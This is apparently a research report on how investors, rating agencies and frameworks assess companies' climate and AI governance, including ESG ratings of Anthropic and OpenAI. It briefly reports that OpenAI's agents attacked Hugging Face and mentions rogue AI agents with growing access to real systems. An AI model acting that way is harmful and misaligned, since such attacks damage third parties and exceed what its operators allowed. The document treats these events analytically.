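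Long-term promises appear to have less effect on emissions. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) examined 1,972 large companies that TPI covers. The number that had committed to net zero emissions, or something similar, rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024, or 63% of the sample. They found little evidence that these commitments led to large or immediate cuts. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a target that an outside body has checked, with a date in the next decade, commits a company to more than an aspiration for 2050 does.

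### What happened when investors pressed

Climate Action 100+ offers one of the best tests of engagement because it began on a known date with a known list of companies. *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2024) uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes at the targeted companies with changes at similar companies outside the list over the same years. If both groups cut their carbon intensity by 10%, the estimated effect of the coalition is zero. Hastreiter measured carbon intensity and targets, and used a language model to analyse companies' climate disclosures.

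He found no evidence that the coalition had improved disclosure or reduced emissions. It led companies to set more ambitious long-term targets, but short-term targets were similar in both groups. According to IPE, more of the targeted companies than of the others had set targets for 2035, and the difference was larger for 2050.

The effect on targets was concentrated among the companies that investors had added at their own discretion. The coalition chose its first 100 companies mainly for their emissions, which left investors little choice. For the later additions, investors may have picked companies where they already had influence, or companies that were about to set targets anyway. Comparing these additions with similar companies reduces this problem but can't remove it, so the effect is least certain for them.

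Altiorem's *The impact of climate engagement* describes an experiment that avoided the selection problem. Researchers worked with an index provider, a firm that compiles the lists of shares that many funds track, and picked 300 of 1,227 companies at random to receive letters. The letters asked the companies to commit to a science-based target and warned that they might otherwise be excluded from climate indices. A year later, 21% of them had committed, compared with 15.7% of the companies that got no letter. That amounts to about 16 extra commitments from 300 letters, at little cost to the sender.

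But Altiorem reports that the share of companies with a validated target was about the same in both groups, at 4.0% and 4.5%. The letters had so far led only to promises to set targets, though a year may be too short to develop a target and get it validated.

Other research is more encouraging about emissions. *Climate risk engagements* (2026) studies companies that one of the world's largest institutional investors engaged on climate. After the engagement, the companies were more likely to adopt science-based targets and disclose climate information, and their emissions intensity fell modestly. Because the investor chose which companies to engage, the cause is less clear than in the experiment. A company's total emissions can also rise while its intensity falls, if it grows fast enough. The paper also found that political backlash against ESG led the investor to engage less on climate, especially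 in industries where climate matters less financially.

Kevin Chuah, a researcher at Wharton, disagrees with Hastreiter more directly. According to the Investor Group on Climate Change, Chuah found that engagement through initiatives such as Climate Action 100+ can reduce emissions, including those of suppliers and customers, particularly when combined with strong climate policy. Both could be partly right, because if investors' pressure works mainly where governments are also pushing, the average effect across many countries could be close to zero. It would then be hard to tell how much of the reduction investors caused.

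### Are targets too cheap?

Critics of management scores argue that setting a target requires almost nothing of a company. An executive who promises net zero by 2050 will have retired long before anyone can check whether the company kept the promise. The promise satisfies an indicator as soon as the company publishes it, and may lead investors to ask about other things. Keating reports in *Study* that TPI Centre research found many leading companies with long-term goals but no interim targets or detailed strategies. Hastreiter's results fit this criticism well, since companies under pressure conceded most on the most distant targets.

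Defenders reply that targets have to come before results. LSEG (2023) argues that a company's measures can take several years to reduce emissions, so investors need some way to judge the company in the meantime. A steelmaker, for example, can't replace its furnaces in the year it adopts a target. If investors waited for the emissions figures, they would find out that the steelmaker had no plan only after it had built another coal-fired furnace.

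Some evidence links emissions targets to real spending. *Accountability of corporate emissions reduction targets* studied companies whose targets fell due in 2020 and found that they invested more in decarbonisation. However, these companies chose to set targets and may have planned the investments first.

The reply is reasonable for a few years, but it gets weaker each year that emissions don't fall. Hastreiter still found no cuts in the August 2025 version of his paper, more than seven years after Climate Action 100+ chose its first companies, although emissions data arrive late. AI developers could reasonably ask for much less time, because they release new models within months, whereas a furnace lasts for decades. A safety policy that works should start to show results in the next few models.

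## The investor coalition on ethical AI and the questionnaires behind it

Investors have also tried engaging companies jointly on AI, much as Climate Action 100+ does on emissions. The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI uses a company benchmark to help decide which technology companies to approach and what to ask them. It began in 2022 by asking companies to publish AI principles, and since 2024 it has also asked for evidence that they follow those principles. Most of the American developers of the most capable models either have given the coalition little attention or aren't on its list.

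The coalition grew out of the Digital Inclusion Benchmark, in which the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) scores technology companies on matters such as internet access, digital skills and privacy. Only 20 of the 150 companies in the 2021 edition had committed to ethical AI principles, according to WBA's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023). WBA wrote to the other 130, and in September 2022 it launched the coalition with investors managing $6.3 trillion, according to AIwire's *The World Benchmarking Alliance Announces Coalition to Address AI Ethical Risks* (2022).

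By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion under management, according to WBA's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). That figure covers everything they manage, and their stakes in the companies they write to are much smaller. Four fund managers lead the investor group: Fidelity International and Boston Common Asset Management since the start, Candriam since the second phase, and Amundi since 2025.

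Fourteen civil society groups, led by Women at the Table and Paradigm Initiative, also belong to the coalition. They share expertise with the investors and campaign at the United Nations, but investors do most of the talking to companies. WBA writes the benchmark's criteria, judges which companies satisfy them, supplies the data, and collects reports of the investors' meetings with companies.

### From principles to implementation

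In the first phase, investors approached 44 companies that had no public AI principles. They asked how each company used AI, how it took ethics into account, who was responsible for this, and whether it was considering a public commitment. Some companies replied that the risks of AI didn't matter to their business. WBA points out that many such firms advertise chatbots, voice control and personalised recommendations on their websites.

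Principles are an easy thing to ask for, and WBA's own figures soon showed how little they guaranteed. By September 2023, 52 of the 200 companies it then assessed had principles, but only eight explained how they put them into practice. In February 2024 the investors therefore set out broader requests in WBA's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024). They asked companies to adopt, and publicly show, four things:

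- ethical principles for developing, using or buying AI;
- strong governance and oversight of AI;
- specific tools and programmes that put the principles into practice, including in individual products;
- assessments of AI's impact, especially on human rights and in high-risk uses.

Investors have a more demanding list of prompts for the meetings themselves. The prompts cover whether the board is responsible for AI and whether the company's governance body can veto a product. Companies are also expected to assess impacts regularly, publish a summary, and show evidence of effective red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a system's safeguards. An investor could learn a good deal from honest answers, but the investors treat the list as flexible, and most of the answers stay private.

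### Five elements and about five points

The benchmark's public score is much simpler. The 2026 edition has one indicator for ethical AI, which WBA's *Methodology for the 2026 Digital Inclusion Benchmark* (2024) divides into five elements:

- The company has AI principles that apply to the whole group.
- It commits to align its practices with a regional or international AI framework.
- Its principles include respect for human rights.
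- It assesses the human rights impact of the AI systems it develops or uses.
- It discloses its AI governance mechanisms.

Each element counts for a fifth of the indicator, and WBA gives no partial credit. The indicator is one of three in a group that contributes 16% of the total score. If the three count equally, ethical AI is worth about 5.3 points out of 100, and each element about 1.1.

A company could satisfy three of the five elements with a single short document that sets out group-wide principles, mentions human rights in them and promises to follow an international framework. That document would earn about 3.2 points, whereas assessing all the company's AI systems for their effects on human rights would earn 1.1. All five elements are policy indicators in the sense used here, and none measures whether the company's AI systems harm fewer people. An impact assessment does at least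 require the company to examine those systems.

The score also leaves out the request about implementation that set the second phase apart. WBA's 2023 draft of the indicator covered whether a company described how it applied its principles, but the final version has no separate element for this. A company might cover it when explaining its governance, but one that does everything investors ask on implementation may still score no higher in the benchmark.

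Companies can't avoid a score by staying silent. A contractor reads their public documents, WBA checks the work, and each company receives a pre-filled questionnaire to correct. New evidence counts only if it is public. Missing information scores zero, and a company that doesn't respond can't appeal. This is a sensible way to handle non-response, but the scores still rest on self-reporting. WBA checks that the documents support the score but doesn't check whether companies do what they describe in them.

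### What companies have published

WBA has counted AI disclosures three times since the coalition's first year, each time among 200 companies. The 2024 figures come from its *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024), and the latest come from its *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, published in January 2026.

| Number of companies that | Sept. 2023 | Sept. 2024 | Jan. 2026 |
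|---|---|---|---|
| have AI principles | 52 | 71 | 77 |
| include human rights in them | 31 | 38 | 41 |
| commit to an AI framework | – | – | 38 |
| have AI governance bodies (2026: explain their AI governance) | 19 | 41 | 24 |
| explain how they apply their principles | 8 | 29 | – |
| assess AI's impact on human rights (2026: comprehensively) | 6 | 16 | 0 |

The falls in the last column probably come from stricter criteria rather than from companies abandoning their committees and assessments. In 2026 WBA gave credit only for comprehensive impact assessments, and no company showed proof of one. The 16 assessments from 2024 would not have met this higher standard. Because the criteria changed, readers can't use these figures to tell whether implementation improved after the coalition began asking for it.

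The number of companies with AI principles is easier to compare across years, and its growth has slowed. WBA found 19 new adopters in 2024 and nine in 2025. Adding those nine to the 71 companies counted in 2024 would give 80, but the 2025 total was slightly lower, so a few companies must have withdrawn their principles or failed the new test.

Microsoft came closest to meeting the standard for impact assessments. Some of its shareholders worried that government agencies had used its products to commit human rights abuses, and Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to investigate. It published the investigation's scope, method and findings, which gave shareholders much more than a statement of principles. WBA doesn't attribute the investigation to the coalition.

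### How much credit the coalition deserves

One piece of evidence that the coalition influenced companies is timing. Among the 100 companies in the first benchmark, the number with AI principles rose from 14 in 2020 to 15 in 2021, then doubled to 30 by early 2023. Some companies also told investors privately that pressure from the coalition had prompted or sped up their disclosure. Outsiders can't check these accounts, but companies have little reason to make them up.

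ChatGPT, however, came out two months after the coalition's launch, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Both gave companies reasons to publish principles even without a letter from an investor. The early 2023 count also came only about six months after the launch, although the investors had issued a joint statement in April 2022. WBA describes the coalition's effect in different ways. Its *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour* describes the progress as "coinciding with" the engagement, and its 2025 report mentions a correlation, but that report's conclusion treats the growth in disclosure as proof that the coalition works.

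The most prominent claim is that 19 of the 44 companies approached in the first phase published their first principles. The 2023 report also gives a total of 19, but it counts 14 companies from the 2021 benchmark and five that WBA first assessed in 2023. Three of those five, HPE, Juniper and NXP, had dated their principles 2021 and don't appear in WBA's later list of companies that investors tried to engage.

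The dates in the 2023 report suggest a smaller effect. Only 17 of the 52 companies had principles dated 2022 or 2023, and six of those, including Dell and Xiaomi, aren't on the engagement list. That leaves 11 companies that the coalition could have influenced, unless some companies had adopted principles earlier but not yet published them. Some of the 11 would surely have acted anyway.

The nine 2025 adopters are similarly mixed. Four had responded to the investors, two had never answered them, and three aren't on the list. ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Uber responded to the investors but still had no public principles in January 2026.

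The coalition probably persuaded a handful of companies to act, or to act sooner. A comparison like Hastreiter's for Climate Action 100+ would give a better estimate, and WBA already has most of the data needed.

### Frontier developers and severe risks

The coalition had contacted 76 companies by November 2025, and 52 had responded. WBA counts a bare acknowledgement as a response, so the number of companies that agreed to a virtual meeting, 31, is a better measure of dialogue.

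The companies contacted include Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, as well as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Microsoft gave investors detailed information and access to its chief responsible AI officer. According to WBA, none of the other large American cloud companies gave more than a cursory acknowledgement. Alibaba and Tencent were generally more responsive. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, responded to WBA's researchers but not to the investors. On average, companies that responded only to WBA's researchers had twice the revenue of those that responded only to investors.

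OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) aren't on the list. The benchmark's rules allow private companies, but the coalition's investors mostly own listed shares, and in December 2025 WBA described AI start-ups as outside such investors' direct reach. Anthropic has since listed, so investors could now write to it as shareholders, though their votes would count for little. At its third-quarter pace, its annual revenue would also far exceed the $30 billion that can qualify a company for the benchmark.

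Even if WBA added these developers, investors would learn very little about severe risks from their scores. None of the AI indicator's five elements is specifically about the kinds of catastrophe that safety frameworks cover, and a developer could satisfy all five without publishing a framework. Under the 2023 draft, WBA reported top marks for Microsoft and two telephone companies, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, though phone companies have little need to test for such dangers. An impact assessment could in principle cover a catastrophe, since that too would violate human rights, but WBA's examples are discrimination, surveillance and misinformation. The investors' questions on red-teaming are more relevant to severe risks, but they don't specify which dangers testers should look for.

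WBA chose this scope deliberately. Its *AI governance at a crossroads* (July 2026) noted that many discussions already cover technical safety and frontier models, and argued that company-level accountability deserves equal attention. Discrimination and surveillance are real harms, and a bank's shareholders may reasonably worry about them more than about biological weapons. But a shareholder who wants to compare Anthropic's safety with Google DeepMind's needs a different rating.

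The coalition was still active in July 2026. The joint expectations that Caldecott described in October, from investors with more than $11 trillion, closely match the coalition's four requests and probably come from it. So far the coalition has relied mostly on dialogue. Its 2025 report recommends that investors escalate when companies don't respond, by approaching their boards, naming them publicly and filing shareholder resolutions. The report took a first step by publishing which companies had responded. WBA is developing a new assessment that will place AI mainly under companies' social impact.

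### The AI Company Data Initiative

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a civil society member of the coalition, surveys a much wider group of companies. It launched the AI Company Data Initiative with UNESCO in 2024 as a free, voluntary scheme, according to Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*. The survey asks companies where they use AI in their products, operations and services, and lets them compare themselves with others in their sector, as Baptista explains in *In Data*. The Foundation bases its approach on UNESCO's recommendations on the ethics of AI and also looks at oversight, impact assessments, workers' rights and the environment.

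Its latest dataset covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. The dataset combines survey answers with public disclosures, so 2,972 is not the number of companies that answered the survey. Thomson Reuters, the Foundation's parent company, describes the analysis as based on publicly available information, which suggests survey answers make up only a small part of it.

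The published findings mostly describe companies as a group. About 44% disclose an AI strategy, but only 13% commit to a recognised governance framework and 2.7% report having a formal register of their AI models, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% conduct no AI impact assessments. Because the data come largely from public documents, it would be safer to say that 72% disclose none.

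Fowler (2026), in *A new standard for AI adoption*, says the Foundation will share the data behind these averages with a network of institutional, private equity and venture capital investors. Investors can use it to see how companies use AI and decide what to raise with them. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) also includes a checklist for meetings with companies and principles for voting on AI at shareholder meetings. The network's venture capital members could be useful because they can hold stakes in developers that aren't publicly traded.

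The survey is better suited to companies that use AI than to those that build frontier models. The report's case studies include a bank, a cement maker and several telephone companies. An investor could use the answers to ask a bank who approves the models it buys and whether anyone keeps a list of them. A frontier developer's answers would show whether it has an oversight process, but not how dangerous its next model might be.

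The initiative resembles CDP's questionnaire but doesn't give companies a public grade. A company that answers gets a comparison with its sector and perhaps some goodwill from investors. A company that doesn't answer can still appear in the dataset through its public documents, but isn't publicly labeled for not answering. If that company has good oversight of its AI but keeps the details private, investors who rely on the dataset can't tell it apart from a company with no oversight.

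## Ratings and investor frameworks applied to Anthropic and OpenAI

As of late November 2026, investors don't seem to have founded any public rating of frontier developers' safety practices, though a small scheme could have escaped notice and some funds may score developers privately. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares these practices, but it comes from a non-profit. An investor who wanted to compare Anthropic with OpenAI could turn to commercial agencies, whose methods have to fit every kind of company, or to a framework that suggests questions and leaves the judgement to the investor.

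### The "high risk" label

As of 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the rating agency Sustainalytics classed the company as a high ESG risk, according to Lupu's article *Sustainalytics* (2026), written for the agency's parent company, Morningstar. Lupu thought that, apart from the valuation, perhaps the most important question for investors was how effectively AI companies manage the risks of increasingly powerful systems. The "high risk" label that Johnson reported the same day is probably the same rating. Johnson also described investors' worries about Anthropic's business model and finances, and older concerns about its governance and transparency.

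An ESG rating covers much more than the safety of a company's models. Anthropic's IPO filing warns that some investors may stay away if they find the company's ESG policies inadequate, according to Raimonde in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*. The filing mentions data centres' use of electricity and water, and the minerals that AI hardware needs. Bailard, an asset manager that Raimonde interviewed, checks AI companies' environmental disclosures for energy demand, water use, and whether their data centres are in communities that already suffer from pollution. A developer could in principle improve its ESG rating by using less water, without making its models safer.

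Kroll, a credit rating agency, rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one notch below investment grade, and bond fund managers expect similar ratings from the larger agencies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). They are concerned about the company's spending commitments, not its safety practices. Many pension funds and insurers face strict rules against buying bonds below investment grade, so a poor credit rating automatically excludes them as lenders, whereas a poor ESG rating excludes only investors who have chosen to follow it.

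### Exposure and management

Sustainalytics' ESG Risk Rating estimates how much ESG risk a company has left unmanaged, so a lower score is better. For each issue it considers financially important to the company, such as data privacy or product safety, the agency estimates the company's exposure, which depends mostly on its industry, and how much of that exposure any company could manage. It then judges how well this company manages that part. The score is the total risk that remains across all the issues. A score under 10 is rated negligible, 10 to 20 low, 20 to 30 medium, 30 to 40 high, and 40 or more severe.

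Here are two hypothetical companies, with all their issues combined and 80% of the exposure manageable in both cases:

| | AI developer | Accounting software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60 | 30 |
| Manageable part (80%) | 48 | 24 |
| Management score | 50% | 30% |
| Managed risk | 24 | 7.2 |
| Unmanaged risk | 36 (high) | 22.8 (medium) |

The developer manages its risks better than the software firm does, but it gets a worse rating because its business is more dangerous. Raising its management score to 75% would reduce its unmanaged risk to 24 and move its rating to medium. Perfect management would still leave it with an unmanaged risk of 12.

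This makes sense for an investor choosing between industries, because a shareholder in both companies bears more risk from the developer. But an investor can't tell from the label alone whether a company is careless or merely in a dangerous business. A developer with an exposure of 45 and a management score of only 20% would have 37.8 points of unmanaged risk, and would also be rated "high". If Sustainalytics used its standard bands for Anthropic, the company scored between 30 and 40, which fits either explanation. An investor comparing Anthropic with OpenAI should ask for the exposure and management figures separately.

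A developer can't easily change its exposure without leaving the business, so to improve its rating it has to raise its management score. Sustainalytics bases that score largely on policies, programmes and certificates. It also counts some measured results, such as emissions, and marks companies down for incidents. A new policy can therefore help as soon as the company publishes it. Safer models help mainly by preventing incidents that would have become public, and may take years to give the developer an advantage over its competitors.

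Morningstar Sustainalytics also relies on what companies publish. It no longer collects non-public information from them for these ratings, and presents the change as an improvement in transparency for investors. Outsiders can now look at the same evidence as the analyst. But some of the best evidence of AI safety work is dangerous to publish in full, such as the details of a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

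### Counting incidents before the listings

Sustainalytics also grades incidents, which is closer to measuring outcomes. Its Controversy Ratings rate events such as lawsuits, accidents and investigations from 1 (mildest) to 5. In 2026 it extended these ratings to an index of about thirty large private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (Morningstar Sustainalytics, *Expanding ESG Transparency in Private Markets*, 2026).

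None of these companies had an event above Category 2 in May 2026. OpenAI's record was longer than Anthropic's, with dozens of incidents:

- OpenAI accounted for more than 70% of the index's controversies over intellectual property, followed by Perplexity and Anthropic. Authors and journalists had brought most of the lawsuits.
- OpenAI had the second-largest number of incidents involving the quality and safety of products, after the chat company Discord.
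- Only OpenAI had events under "social impact of products", because of allegations that misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to harmful incidents. One lawsuit in Florida alleges that it helped mass shooters.

OpenAI's longer list doesn't necessarily mean it is less careful than Anthropic. A product with more users draws more complaints, and Sustainalytics doesn't divide its counts by the number of users. An investor can also learn very little from copyright cases about whether a developer could stop a model from carrying out a cyberattack.

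Sustainalytics' measure of an incident's financial risk favours companies with high valuations. For a private company, it compares the likely cost with the company's market valuation and adjusts for its financial health. OpenAI's valuation in the index was about $842 billion, so a hypothetical $1 billion settlement would cost it 0.12% of its value. The same settlement would cost Discord 13%. This is reasonable if the valuation is right, but if investors have overvalued a developer because they underestimate the danger of its models, the inflated valuation will also make its incidents look less risky. Sustainalytics rates an incident's impact on other people separately, and that rating has less of this problem.

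A higher category can matter because most sustainable funds, which together held about $3.5 trillion in May 2026, exclude companies with severe controversies. Meta, whose social networks have faced years of lawsuits and investigations over harm to users, has reached Category 4 for impact and Category 3 for risk on product quality and safety. Sustainalytics expects the most prominent private companies to accumulate incidents about as fast as listed software companies. OpenAI's ratings could therefore worsen as it attracts more scrutiny, even if its conduct stays the same.

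Incident ratings also come too late to warn anyone about the first serious incident. These Sustainalytics ratings were low in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later confirmed the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

After that attack, Sustainalytics returned to the two developers in *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026), which compares them on six dimensions: political and societal stewardship, integrity, risk and safety, accountability, transparency, and environmental stewardship. Its two main cases are the Hugging Face attack and the US government directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw its flagship model, Fable 5, worldwide within days of its launch. Sustainalytics treats the directive as evidence of how suddenly a government can intervene, and links it to a swing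 in Anthropic's valuation.

The same report lists six signals for investors to watch, covering business customers' adoption of the products, whether those customers stay, and what the company discloses. Sustainalytics hopes these signals will reveal problems before they affect revenue or margins. The signals might do so for a developer whose products leak customers' data. They are less likely to reveal a danger that customers can't see, since a company may renew its subscription to a model even if that model is also very good at helping someone design a pathogen.

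### Two other commercial scores

PitchBook, another research company owned by Morningstar, gave a verdict on Anthropic before the listing that sounds very different. In a June report, *Anthropic*, Rolfes (2026) scored the company 8.2 out of 10 for quality and OpenAI 4.8. He then divided each company's valuation by its score, which gave $117.7 billion per point of quality for Anthropic and $177.5 billion for OpenAI, and concluded that the market had mispriced one of them. He called Anthropic the highest-quality AI company approaching the public markets, largely because of the strength of its business.

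One part of Morningstar rates Anthropic high quality and another rates it high risk. These ratings are compatible because a growing, well-run business can also carry a lot of ESG risk. But neither is a safety grade, and reading them that way would lead to opposite, mistaken conclusions. Rolfes does take safety incidents seriously, and in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* he describes rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as agents get more autonomy and access to real systems.

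S&P Global, another large rating company, asks about AI in its yearly questionnaire on corporate sustainability. In 2024 it added a voluntary question on whether a company has a policy for governing AI. Hüsing and Almtoft's *AI adoption is soaring, but few companies are measuring its impact* reports that 1,249 of about 13,000 companies answered, and 36% of those had such a policy. That is about 450 companies, or 3.5% of the total, though many that didn't answer may also have had one. Policies written specifically for AI mostly dealt with privacy. This is the simplest kind of policy indicator, and Anthropic and OpenAI would both have satisfied it years ago.

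### Railpen's framework

Railpen, which manages more than £34 billion for British railway workers' pensions, has written a framework for judging how companies govern AI. It developed the framework with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability for its own use, and then made it available to other investors. Railpen's *Achieving effective AI governance* divides the questions into four pillars:

- Governance: who on the board and among the managers is responsible for AI, and what policies the company has.
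- Strategy: how much AI matters to the company's business.
- Risk management: how the company identifies and manages AI's risks and impacts, and whether it consults the people affected.
- Performance reporting: what the company reports publicly about AI.

An investor using Railpen's framework first identifies which of its holdings face the greatest risks from AI, then uses the framework to assess those companies and prepare for meetings with them. Railpen suggests questions, gives examples of good disclosure, and encourages investors to lobby for better regulation. The assessment helps an investor decide what to press for and is not a public ranking of companies.

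Like many climate frameworks, Railpen's framework is almost entirely about management. Its performance pillar covers whether a company reports on AI, and a company can report candidly on a system that does great harm. Railpen would probably answer that investors are better at judging governance than technology. It says that people who do this kind of work are rarely AI experts but have seen many other companies handle other risks. That argument is reasonable for a bank or a retailer but less convincing for a frontier developer, because two boards with identical committees can oversee models with very different safeguards.

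Railpen also restricts the framework to short- and medium-term risks, because it considers the long-term capabilities and risks of AI "virtually unknown". Its examples of losses include a one-day fall of 9% in Alphabet's shares, which wiped out about $100 billion after its chatbot Bard got a fact wrong, and a €15 million fine for OpenAI for breaking European privacy law. Bard's error was harmless but led to a far larger loss than OpenAI's privacy violation, for which the fine was tiny relative to the company's size. If share prices react like this, investors who look only at past losses will worry more about embarrassing mistakes than about dangerous ones.

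The framework applies both to companies that develop AI and to those that only use it. Railpen argues that investors have neglected the companies that only use AI, which make up most of a diversified fund's portfolio. But a framework broad enough for both groups can't include many questions specific to developers, such as what they would do if a new model were better at hacking than its safeguards allow for.

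### Silicon Boundaries

Silicon Boundaries starts with society instead of the company. Caldecott and his colleagues at Oxford and Theia Finance Labs, a research group, borrow the idea of a safe operating space and define a boundary as the point at which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. If AI displaces 2% of a country's workers each year and the country can retrain 3%, the country is within that boundary. It would cross the boundary if displacement doubled, but could move the boundary by retraining more people.

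Using too little AI has a cost in this framework too, since society loses the benefits and investors lose money on capacity that nobody needs. Combining the danger to society with the danger to investments gives four scenarios:

| | Low risk to society | High risk to society |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of investment losses | Goldilocks | Gilded Cage |
| High risk of investment losses | Luddite | Icarus |

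In Gilded Cage, AI does serious harm and leaves a two-tier economy, but people who invested in AI do well. A rating based only on risks to shareholders would miss this.

The framework is for assessing whether any given company expands or shrinks the safe operating space, and how. In October 2026 the team published a draft reading of Anthropic based on the public record, including the company's registration statement, and found that Anthropic directly touches on at least 20 of the framework's 45 boundaries. This count is not a score, because a developer could touch on a boundary by displacing workers or by funding their retraining, and a company that touched on fewer boundaries might do more damage at each. The team plans to publish full assessments of Anthropic and other companies.

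Caldecott sets out fifteen questions for investors that help explain why a single score would be hard to agree on. Five are about the frontier, including whether to slow progress and whether developers should submit to independent audits. Three are about the concentration of power, and seven are about uses of AI, such as military work. Each question has two possible answers, which allows 32,768 sets of beliefs. In practice the answers are related, and the team groups them into seven outlooks. Safety-first investors worry most about catastrophe and loss of control, security-first investors fear that a rival power will gain a decisive lead, and growth-first investors fear moving too slowly.

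Investors can use an online tool to find out in about five minutes which outlook is closest to their own. The tool classifies investors rather than developers, but investors could still find it useful before buying a rating.

### Why raters disagree

Rating agencies often reach different results even when they claim to measure the same thing. The standard study, *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), compared the ESG ratings that six large agencies, including Sustainalytics, MSCI and S&P Global, had given to 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. At 0.54, one agency's ratings account for only about 29% of the variation in another's. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation above 0.9.

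To find out why, the three researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and rebuilt each rating from them. They could then separate three sources of disagreement:

- Measurement, at 56%: agencies score the same category with different indicators. One might judge how a company treats workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of labour cases against it.
- Scope, at 38%: agencies include different categories. One counts lobbying, for instance, and another ignores it.
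- Weight, at 6%: agencies disagree about how much each category should count.

They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that gave a company a high mark in one category was more likely to give it high marks in others, as if the analysts' overall impression of the company affected each mark.

Perhaps the most useful finding for AI is that weights account for only a small share of the disagreement between ratings. Two agencies could agree on the weights and still rank developers in opposite orders, if one scores cybersecurity by reading the developer's security policy and the other by counting break-ins. Yet arguments about a rating often focus on whether safety tests should count for 20% or 40%. Scope could well matter more for AI than it did for the companies in the study, because investors disagree so much on whether military work or open release should count at all.

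Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* that rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. More disclosure gives analysts more to interpret, and there are few settled rules for interpreting it. Requiring AI developers to publish longer safety frameworks may therefore not bring different agencies' ratings of the same developer closer together.

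Agencies can reasonably reply that investors learn from different opinions. Credit agencies all predict whether a borrower will repay, which can later be checked, but there is no agreed equivalent for ESG. The 2014 data are also old, and in 2018 Sustainalytics replaced the kind of rating used in that study with its present one. *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News* (Serafeim and Yoon, 2022) found that the average of several agencies' ratings helped to predict later good and bad ESG news, though less well when the agencies disagreed. An investor with several ratings of Anthropic should probably take the average seriously and treat wide disagreement as a reason to look at the evidence.

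### Credit for promises

Raters could agree with one another and still reward the wrong thing. In *Tilting the Wrong Firms?*, Bams and van der Kroft (2022) separated what companies promised about sustainability from what they later achieved. They found that companies that promised more tended to get higher ratings from prominent agencies, while those that achieved more tended to get lower ones. Investors who chose highly rated companies would then have directed money towards companies with worse results and made capital cheaper for them.

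Their explanation is that investors and agencies can't observe a company's true performance, at least not in time, so they rely partly on what the company says it will do. A company with poor results has the most to gain from promising better ones and, as critics of climate targets point out, such promises are easy to make.

One possible reply is that companies with the largest problems come under the most pressure to make plans, so promises and poor results could occur together without anyone inflating anything. Another is that an agency that measures financial risk, as Sustainalytics does, may say it never set out to reward environmental or social achievements. This is a better defense of the agency than of an investor who buys the rating to reward good conduct.

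The finding is about ESG in general, and nobody has repeated it for AI safety. It fits the evidence that net-zero commitments have had little effect on emissions. AI developers have the same opportunity, since a safety framework is largely promises about models that don't exist yet. Investors could test whether the problem carries over to AI by recording each developer's commitments and rating now, then checking after two or three model generations which developers kept them.

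### What European law requires of raters

Since 2 July 2026, EU Regulation 2024/3005 has governed companies that provide ESG ratings in the EU. Providers need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises them and can fine them up to 10% of their annual turnover. Existing providers had four months to apply, and small providers can begin under lighter rules. Providers based outside the EU, including many of the largest, need a recognised route into the EU market.

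A rater now has to publish the main features of its method, its data sources and their limitations. It must also state whether a rating measures the financial risk to the company, the company's effect on the world, or both. A reader could then see that a "high risk" label on a developer like Anthropic refers to the risk to shareholders' money. If a rater combines environmental, social and governance scores into one, it must disclose the weight of each. Clients and rated companies are entitled to more detail than the public. Before issuing its first rating of a company, a rater must let the company point out factual errors.

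Other rules concern conflicts of interest. An agency that sells a company advice on improving its score has a reason to rate that company generously, so the law restricts raters from selling consulting, and some other services, from the same business. Companies can still pay for their own ratings.

The law generally exempts ratings that an investor makes only for its own use, and those that non-profits publish for non-commercial purposes. A fund that applied Railpen's framework to its own holdings would probably not need authorisation, and neither would a think tank that graded developers for free. If investors created an AI safety rating and sold it, they would have to comply with the law.

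Better disclosure should reduce one problem that Berg and his colleagues identified, because buyers can see more easily why two agencies disagree. But the EU deliberately left raters free to choose their methods, so an agency can still give an AI developer full marks for a testing policy that nobody follows, as long as it discloses that it scores policies rather than whether they are followed.

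## The AI Safety Index: expert grades and a company survey

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers on how responsibly they build and release their models. It covers only safety, so it comes closer than a commercial ESG rating to what an investor worried about catastrophe would want. But the institute is an American non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, and investors neither run nor commission the index. No investor seems to have said publicly that it uses the grades to choose shares or to press a developer. The institute mentions investors among those who have to trust developers' own accounts of their safety tests, but it describes the index's users as policymakers, researchers and practitioners.

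The institute publishes the index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, which came out on 7 July, is the fourth.

### From evidence to grades

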